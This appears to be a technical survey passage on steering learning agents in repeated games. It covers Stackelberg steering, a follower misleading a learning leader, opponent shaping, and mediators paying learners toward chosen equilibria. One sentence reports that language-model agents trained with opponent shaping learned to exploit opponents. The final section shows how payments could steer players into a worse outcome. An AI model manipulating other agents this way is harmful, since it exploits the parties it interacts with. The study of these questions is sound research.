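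When the learner has two actions and always shifts towards the better reply to the steerer's last mix, the steerer can use binary search to find the boundary where the better reply changes. In the first game, the learner moves towards Left if the probability of Top was above 0.5 and towards Right if it was below. Halving the interval ten times locates the boundary to within 0.001.

In another case the learner follows a noisy gradient method, and the steerer knows its step sizes. By playing one action repeatedly and averaging the learner's responses, the steerer estimates one row of payoffs at a time. If $f(T)$ is the learner's regret and the steerer's estimation error after exploring is of order $g(T)/T$, its total shortfall from the Stackelberg value is of order

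$$\sqrt{T f(T)}+g(T)+\left(\frac{T}{g(T)}\right)^2 .$$

The first term is the shortfall from keeping a safe margin. It also appears in the calculation for a steerer that knows everything, and Zhang and colleagues show that it is essentially unavoidable. With $f(T)=\sqrt T$, it is $T^{3/4}$. Choosing $g(T)=T^{2/3}$ makes the other two terms $T^{2/3}$, which grows more slowly, so having to learn the payoffs adds little to the shortfall in a long game.

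Mean-based learners are much harder to explore because they respond to the average of everything the steerer has played, so the steerer can't test a new mix without shifting that average. Suppose the steerer has played Top 30% of the time and wants to see how the learner responds to 60%. After 1,000 rounds, this takes 750 rounds of playing only Top, and after a million rounds it takes 750,000. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues cite earlier work showing that the number of rounds a steerer needs to approximate its Stackelberg value can grow exponentially with the number of actions the learner has.

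They therefore look for a *local* Stackelberg strategy, one that the steerer can't improve much by a small change. Their algorithm moves the average gradually towards higher payoffs while the learner's reply stays the same. When the reply changes, it locates the boundary by binary search and looks for neighbouring regions with higher payoffs. Some of these regions are too thin to find by random search, so it searches along the boundaries it has already found, which reduces the dimension of the search by one each time.

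The number of rounds is polynomial in the number of actions but exponential in $1/(\varepsilon\delta)$, where $\delta$ is the size of the changes considered and $\varepsilon\delta$ is the improvement the steerer is willing to miss. Some exponential dependence is unavoidable, because one round at time $t$ can move the average by only about $1/t$, so the distance covered by time $t$ grows like $\ln t$. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues construct games in which the steerer must follow a path of length about $1/\varepsilon$. Following that path takes about 22,000 rounds at $\varepsilon=0.1$ and 485 million at $\varepsilon=0.05$, ignoring constants. A local optimum may also be far worse than the global one, though both give the steerer the same payoff in commonly studied security games, where a defender spreads limited guards over several targets.

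### A follower that misleads a learning leader

The player that commits first can also be the learner. Güçlü, Bose and Başar (2026), in *Learning under Bounded Manipulation for Quadratic Incentive Design*, study a leader that announces an incentive rule and then must estimate a follower's private number $\zeta$ from the follower's actions. The follower can steer the leader by acting against its own immediate interest to distort that estimate.

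The leader picks $u$ and the follower picks $v$. Their costs are

$$(\zeta-u-v)^2+2u^2+\beta v^2\quad\text{for the leader},\qquad(\zeta-u-v)^2+v^2\quad\text{for the follower}.$$

The leader sees $v$ with some noise and sets $u$ by a fixed linear formula that contains its current estimate $z$ of $\zeta$. If $z=\zeta$, the follower's selfish choice is also the one the leader would have picked for it. But the follower prefers a wrong estimate. At $\beta=3/2$, when it departs from its selfish choice by $m$, its cost in that round is

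$$1.44\,m^2+0.077\,(z-3\zeta)^2$$

plus a constant. It would like the leader to believe that $\zeta$ is three times as large as it is, and it pays for every distortion.

Güçlü and colleagues give the follower a manipulation budget $C_T$, which limits the expected total of the first term over $T$ rounds. The leader's regret, meaning its extra cost compared with knowing $\zeta$, then grows in proportion to

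$$\max\{\log T,\;\min\{C_T,\,T\}\}.$$

Without manipulation, the squared error of an average of $t$ noisy observations is about $1/t$, and these errors sum to about $\log T$ over $T$ rounds. A manipulation budget $C_T$ smaller than $\log T$ doesn't change the rate at which regret grows. A larger budget raises the regret in proportion to $C_T$, and at $C_T=T$ the leader keeps losing a constant amount per round.

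The lower bound comes from imitation. A follower can behave exactly like one with a slightly different $\zeta$ by adding a constant to every action. A budget of $C_T$ allows a shift of about $\sqrt{C_T/T}$, which produces a squared error of about $C_T/T$ per round and $C_T$ in total. If the leader could tell the two types apart, the follower would gain from imitation, so a nearly rational follower would imitate. The bound holds for every learning rule, and a simple rule matches it. Under this rule, the leader averages its observations, corrected for the known effect of its own estimates, and caps the result at the largest plausible value. The leader doesn't need to know the follower's budget to do this.

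Manipulation can even help a leader whose learning rule is poor. In one example at $\beta=3/2$, the leader uses only the last observation and forgets to rescale it, so on average it estimates $0.46\zeta$. The follower wants $3\zeta$ and pushes the estimate upwards, which brings it closer to the truth. If the budget per round is $c$, the leader's average regret in a long game is

$$0.1461-0.0460\sqrt c+1.305\,c\qquad\text{for } c\le0.01 .$$

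The regret falls from 0.1461 to 0.1457 at $c=0.0003$, which is close to the minimum, and returns to its original level at about $c=0.0012$. At $c=0.01$ it is 0.1546. Manipulation therefore reduces the regret by at most 0.3%, and a leader that rescaled its observations would remove the bias itself. At $\beta=2$, manipulation hurts this leader as soon as $c$ rises above zero.

### Opponent shaping

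Planning a whole game is hard, but a steerer can instead look one learning step ahead. In *opponent shaping*, each player has a policy with adjustable parameters, and the steerer accounts for how its own parameters will affect the learner's next update. The usual alternative is to treat other agents as part of the environment, which Garrido-Merchán points out is correct only while those agents stay fixed.

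Let $V_1(\theta_1,\theta_2)$ and $V_2(\theta_1,\theta_2)$ be the expected returns of the steerer and the learner. The learner takes a gradient step $\Delta\theta_2=\eta\,\nabla_{\theta_2}V_2$. To first order, the steerer's return after this step is $V_1+\Delta\theta_2^\top\nabla_{\theta_2}V_1$. Differentiating through $\Delta\theta_2$ gives the steerer's update direction,

$$\nabla_{\theta_1}V_1+\eta\,\big(\nabla_{\theta_1}\nabla_{\theta_2}V_2\big)\,\nabla_{\theta_2}V_1 .$$

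An ordinary learner follows only the first term. The second term has the same purpose as the correction in the implicit gradient, but it accounts for one step of learning instead of the learner's final policy. Its matrix describes how the steerer's parameters change the direction in which the learner improves.

Foerster, Chen and colleagues introduced this rule in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2018) and tested it on the iterated prisoner's dilemma. Each player loses 1 per round if both cooperate and 2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector loses nothing and the other loses 3. A policy consists of five probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each possible outcome of the previous round. Two ordinary gradient learners usually ended up defecting, while two players using the new rule mostly learned to copy each other's last move and so cooperated.

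This result requires a repeated game. In a single round with these payoffs, defecting raises a player's payoff by 1 whatever the other does, so the matrix of second derivatives is zero and the steerer can't influence the learner's gradient. In the repeated game, a steerer that rewards cooperation in the next round makes cooperation worthwhile for the learner, which changes the learner's next gradient step.

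The original rule needs the learner's payoffs, its step size, its parameters or an estimate of them, and second derivatives, which are noisy when estimated from experience. By 2025, researchers had found ways around these requirements. *Advantage Alignment Algorithms* (Duque, Aghajohari et al., 2025) shows that earlier shaping methods in effect make an agent favour actions that are good for an opponent who has been good to it. The paper's method builds in this preference directly, without differentiating through the opponent's update. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) applies shaping to language models, which learned to exploit opponents in competitive games and to lead them to cooperate in others. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (2026), agents train against a wide variety of partners and learn to adapt within a single episode. This adaptability makes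 them open to extortion, and when two such agents try to shape each other, they end up cooperating.

Mutual shaping doesn't always end so well. The formula assumes that the opponent is an ordinary learner, which is false if both players use it. Letcher, Foerster and colleagues (2019), in *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games*, give an example in which the players choose numbers $x$ and $y$ and pay costs of

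$$(x+y)^2-2x\qquad\text{and}\qquad(x+y)^2-2y .$$

Two ordinary learners settle where $x+y=1$, and their costs add up to 0. If both shape, each raises its own number, expecting the other to lower its number in response. They settle where $x+y=1/(1-2\eta)$, which is 1.25 for $\eta=0.1$, and their costs add up to 0.625. If only the first player shapes, $x$ keeps rising and $y$ keeps falling, so the first player's cost drops without limit while the second player's rises. Each player therefore has a reason to shape an ordinary learner, but both are worse off when both shape than when neither does.

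## Paying learners to reach a chosen outcome

When a game has several stable outcomes, learners who play it without being steered can settle on a poor one. A *mediator* outside the game can steer them to a better outcome by paying them for certain actions. As in Zhang and Parkes's policy teaching, the added rewards are real, so the mediator doesn't need to deceive anyone. But here several learners respond to one another as well as to the payments.

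### A payment that can stop

Huang, Thoma and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Steer Markovian Agents under Model Uncertainty*, illustrate this with a *stag hunt*, in which two players each choose to hunt or gather:

| | Hunt | Gather |
|---|---|---|
| Hunt | 5, 5 | 0, 4 |
| Gather | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

It is a Nash equilibrium for both players to hunt, and also for both to gather. If the other player hunts with probability $p$, hunting earns $5p$ on average and gathering earns $4p+2(1-p)=2+2p$, so hunting is better only when $p$ exceeds 2/3. Below 2/3, the mediator has to pay more than $2-3p$ for hunting. Above 2/3, the mediator can stop paying, because each player hunts often enough to make hunting worthwhile for the other. Huang and colleagues compare this to a clean technology that gets cheaper as more people buy it, which would need a subsidy only until enough people had switched.

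Suppose both players start with a 50% chance of hunting and use exponential weights with a step size of 0.01. Without payments, they drift towards gathering. If the mediator pays 1 for each hunt, both reach 70% after about 110 rounds, at a cost of about 65 per player. If the mediator stops there, the players need about 485 more rounds to reach 95%. Paying throughout gets them to 95% in about 250 rounds, at a cost of about 180 per player. A mediator with a deadline may therefore keep paying even once the players would move towards hunting without payments.

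### Learners that respond only to the present

Huang and colleagues study *Markovian* learners, whose next joint policy depends only on their current one and the current rewards:

$$\pi_{t+1}\sim f(\cdot\mid\pi_t,\,r+u_t),$$

where $r$ is the game's own reward and $u_t\ge0$ is the payment. They chose this model partly because people tend to give too much weight to recent experience. The mediator has $T$ steps and only one attempt, since it can't reset the learners. It doesn't know the learning rule $f$, but it has a finite list $\mathcal F$ of candidates and can simulate each one. It looks for a strategy that maximises

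$$\frac1{|\mathcal F|}\sum_{f\in\mathcal F}\mathbb E_f\Big[\beta\,G(\pi_{T+1})-\sum_{t=1}^{T}C(\pi_t,u_t)\Big].$$

Here $G$ measures how good the final policy is for the mediator, $C$ is the expected payment and $\beta$ is the weight on the goal. The strategy may use the whole history of policies and payments, because that history is the mediator's only evidence about which candidate is right.

If the mediator knows $f$, it can bring learners that use *natural policy gradient* (the same as exponential weights in a one-shot game) as close to the best value of $G$ as it likes. The proof requires that the learners start with some probability on every action, that small changes in policy change $G$ only slightly, and that $T$ and the largest permitted payment are big enough. The learners' estimates of their actions' values may be noisy or biased, as long as they correlate well enough with the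 true values.

The proof constructs a series of payments. In the stag hunt, the log-odds of hunting change by $\alpha(3q-2+u)$ per step, where $\alpha$ is the step size, $q$ is the other player's probability of hunting and $u$ is the payment. The mediator can choose $u$ so that the log-odds move towards the target in equal steps. To get from 50% to 95% in 500 steps at $\alpha=0.01$, it sets $u=2.59-3q$. This is negative once $q$ exceeds 86%, so the mediator then pays the players to *gather*, which keeps them from reaching the target early. The construction therefore proves that a path exists, but the path can be wasteful. The target also need not be an equilibrium, in which case the learners may leave it as soon as the payments end.

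If the mediator doesn't know $f$, it must be able to identify the rule in time. Let $G_{\max}$ be the largest possible value of $G$. A final gap of at most $\varepsilon$ is achievable if two conditions hold:

- some early series of payments lets the mediator pick the right candidate by maximum likelihood with probability at least $1-\varepsilon/(2G_{\max})$;
- the remaining steps are enough to get within $\varepsilon/2$ of the best value, wherever the learners are by then.

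### Testing the mediator

In one test on the stag hunt, the learners' step size was random, with a mean of either 0.7 or 1.0. The mediator didn't know which, but saw a sample at each step. A run succeeded if the final gap was at most 0.01.

| Mediator's strategy | Success, mean 0.7 | Payment, mean 0.7 | Success, mean 1.0 | Payment, mean 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Designed for 0.7 | 99% | 10.6 | 100% | 8.2 |
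| Designed for 1.0 | 13% | 7.6 | 100% | 5.6 |
| Updates its belief | 87% | 10.5 | 99% | 6.1 |

With fast learners, updating the belief reduced payments by a quarter compared with the strategy designed for slow learners. But with slow learners, it cost almost as much as that strategy and failed 13% of the time. A mediator that cares mainly about reaching the target would do better to assume that the learners are slow.

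Finding the best history-dependent strategy takes too much computation when there are many candidates, so Huang and colleagues split the task into exploring and then steering. They tested this on ten players who all had to choose the same action. Each player was either ordinary or "avaricious", meaning that it learned more slowly when payments exceeded a threshold. The threshold had two possible values, so each player could be one of three types, giving $3^{10}=59{,}049$ combinations. A trained exploration strategy identified the players' types almost perfectly in 30 steps, while random payments took more than 300. The final results were close to those of a mediator that knew the types from the start.

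### Learners with low regret

Zhang, Farina and colleagues (2023), in *Steering No-Regret Learners to a Desired Equilibrium*, assume only that the learners' regret stays below a known bound that grows more slowly than $T$. They prove that no fixed total budget is then enough to steer the learners in games of every length. In a stag hunt, for example, gathering is the best reply to gathering, so two players who both gather add nothing to their regret. They can keep gathering, or return to it after many rounds of hunting, and the mediator has to pay again each time it wants them to switch to hunting.

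The *average* payment can still shrink to zero. The mediator offers each hunter a small bonus $a$, plus 2 if the other player gathers. Hunting then earns $5+a$ against a hunter, where gathering earns 4, and $2+a$ against a gatherer, where gathering earns 2. Hunting is better by at least $a$ in both cases, so a player with regret $R$ gathers at most $R/a$ times. Each player therefore receives at most

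$$aT+\frac{2R}{a},$$

which is smallest at $a=\sqrt{2R/T}$. Over a million rounds with a regret of 1,000, each player gathers at most 2.2% of the time and receives at most 0.09 per round. Over 100 million rounds with a regret of 10,000, the average payment is at most 0.03. The bound on the total still rises, from about 89,000 to 2.8 million.

Zhang, Farina and colleagues' general formula works the same way for any one-shot game and any equilibrium in which nobody randomises. With payoffs between 0 and 1, the mediator pays a player who takes the target action $a$, plus 1 if anyone else departs from the target. The extra 1 protects the player against others' departures, and the mediator seldom has to pay it because departures become rare. If regret over $T$ rounds grows like $\sqrt T$, the average payment and the distance from the equilibrium both fall like $T^{-1/4}$.

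### Why the strategies differ

Huang's mediator can stop paying because it has a model of what the learners will do next. Once both players are likely enough to hunt, their learning rule leads them to the chosen outcome without further payment. Zhang's mediator has only a bound on the learners' regret, which doesn't guarantee this, so it has to keep its offer open for the whole game.

Exponential weights with a suitable step size satisfies both assumptions, so the same two players could face either mediator. A mediator that knows the learning rule can plan a short intervention, but may fail if its list of candidates doesn't include the true rule. A mediator that knows only a bound on regret has guarantees that hold for every learner within that bound, but they concern long-run averages and may mean little over 500 rounds.

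### What the mediator must observe

The mediator sees each player's choice in a one-shot game, but in a game with several moves it may see only what happened, not what the players would have done in situations that did not arise. Zhang, Farina and colleagues prove that payments can then fail whatever fixed limit is set on them per round, even if the learners have no regret at all.

Their example is a stag hunt with $n$ players. At random, either one player hunts alone, where hare is worth 1/2 and stag nothing, or all players hunt together and choose in turn. In the joint hunt, everyone gets 1 if all pick stag, but the hunt ends and everyone gets nothing as soon as one player picks hare. Players don't know which situation they are in. Suppose all of them pick hare. The mediator could reward a lone player for picking stag, but it would have to keep paying after everyone had switched. To avoid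 this, it can instead reward a player who opens a joint hunt with stag and is followed by someone who picks hare. This happens only $1/n$ as often as hunting alone, so the payment has to exceed $n/2$.

A mediator that sees the players' full strategies avoids this problem. A mediator that doesn't see them can let its largest payment grow slowly with $T$, but the bound on the average payment then falls only like $T^{-1/8}$, so halving the bound takes 256 times as many rounds instead of 16. In experiments on four games, including a simple form of poker and a small version of Battleship, a maximum payment of 8 or less was usually enough to reach the exact equilibrium.

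Huang and colleagues also tested a mediator that saw only recent play. The learners were neural networks playing a stag hunt on a small grid. The mediator still steered them to hunt the stag, while unsteered learners ended up hunting hares.

*Steering No-Regret Agents in MFGs under Model Uncertainty* (Widmer, Huang and He, 2025) studies very large populations of interchangeable learners, such as drivers on a road network. The mediator doesn't know the rewards or how actions change the state, and each round it gets noisy reward readings from one random learner. The mediator's average shortfall from the best outcome still goes to zero, but it must observe exactly how the whole population is distributed over states and actions.

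If the best equilibrium for the mediator involves randomising, vanishing payments may not be enough, and the mediator then has to recommend actions to the players as well. Huang's mediator gives no advice, but it steered learners to the 50:50 equilibrium of matching pennies, where unsteered learners cycle. It could do this because it knew how its learners would respond to each payment.

### Unknown preferences and lasting payments

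To use the payment formula for low-regret learners, the steerer must know an equilibrium, which requires some knowledge of the players' payoffs. In the last section, a steerer without this knowledge could not always learn enough from its own play. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Game by Paying the Agents*, show that it can learn enough by paying the players.

With one learner, the mediator starts by paying 1 for every action. After each round, it lowers the payments for the actions the learner favours and raises the others, keeping the total constant. Over time, the average payments offset the differences in the learner's own payoffs. If action A is worth 0.4 more than B, the average payments approach 0.8 for A and 1.2 for B, and the mediator can calculate the difference from them. With several learners, the mediator does this for one at a time while paying the others to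 follow signals that hold them to fixed actions, and repeats the process for every combination of actions. Ten players with two actions each have 1,024 combinations. Any method needs at least roughly as many rounds as there are combinations, so this approach is impractical for large groups.

Once it knows the payoffs, the mediator maximises its own utility minus what it pays, so its payments need not shrink to zero. In the one-round prisoner's dilemma from the last section, defecting always earns 1 more, so the mediator has to pay each player slightly more than 1 in every round to sustain cooperation. The mediator gains from this if it values mutual cooperation at more than about 2 per round. Zhang, Chen and colleagues prove that their method's average result approaches the best that any mediator, even one that knows the game from the start, can guarantee against low-regret learners.

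None of this helps a mediator with a small fixed budget. Huang and colleagues count payments as a cost but set no limit on the total, and leave budget constraints to future work.

### Learners who anticipate the payments

A player who realises that payments will stop once everyone hunts has a reason to keep gathering. Huang's avaricious players behave somewhat like this, but each still follows a rule on the mediator's list, so the test covers only the kinds of greed that the mediator has modelled.

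The basic offer from Zhang, Farina and colleagues is the same in every round, so a player can't improve it by holding out. Players could still collude by taking turns to depart from the target so that the other collects the insurance. In the stag hunt they would earn less this way, because one hunter and one gatherer receive $6+a$ together, while two hunters receive $10+2a$. Collusion could be profitable in a game where the players earn little at the target. The theorem rules it out by assuming low regret, since each colluding player would have high regret.

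A learner with low regret can also be slow to respond. Zhang, Chen and colleagues point out that a learner whose regret is $-K$ for every action can do anything for about the next $K$ rounds without exceeding its regret bound. To address this, they send a new signal when they begin to study a learner, and assume that its regret is low for each signal separately. Widmer and colleagues instead assume low regret over every stretch of rounds.

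A mediator could also plan for a learner that looks far ahead. Kudo and Akimoto consider a single follower that responds optimally over the long run to the leader's announced policy. For example, the leader could be a website owner who sets bonuses and the follower a customer. No step of their algorithm makes the leader's policy worse, but a policy that is best from every starting state may not exist. In their example, the leader wants the follower to stay where it is, and can keep it in one state only by threatening to penalise it in the other. With a discount factor of 0.9, the leader can get 10 from the first state and 9 from the second, or the reverse, but never 10 from both. The method requires the leader to know the follower's best responses.

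### Who chooses the outcome

The mathematics works for a wide range of objectives. Huang and colleagues allow any function of the final policy as the goal, and Widmer and colleagues require only that small changes in the population's behaviour have small effects on the mediator's utility. Zhang, Farina and colleagues mostly aim for the highest total payoff in their experiments, but one of their proofs uses a mediator whose goal is to make the players do as badly as possible.

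In the stag hunt, harmful steering takes a smaller initial payment than helpful steering. Moving two players from gathering to hunting takes more than 2, while moving them from hunting to gathering takes only slightly more than 1. A seller of the cheaper, dirtier technology could pay the players to gather until each hunts less than two-thirds of the time, then stop paying. Each player would end up with 2 per round instead of 5, even though accepting the payments looked worthwhile at every step.
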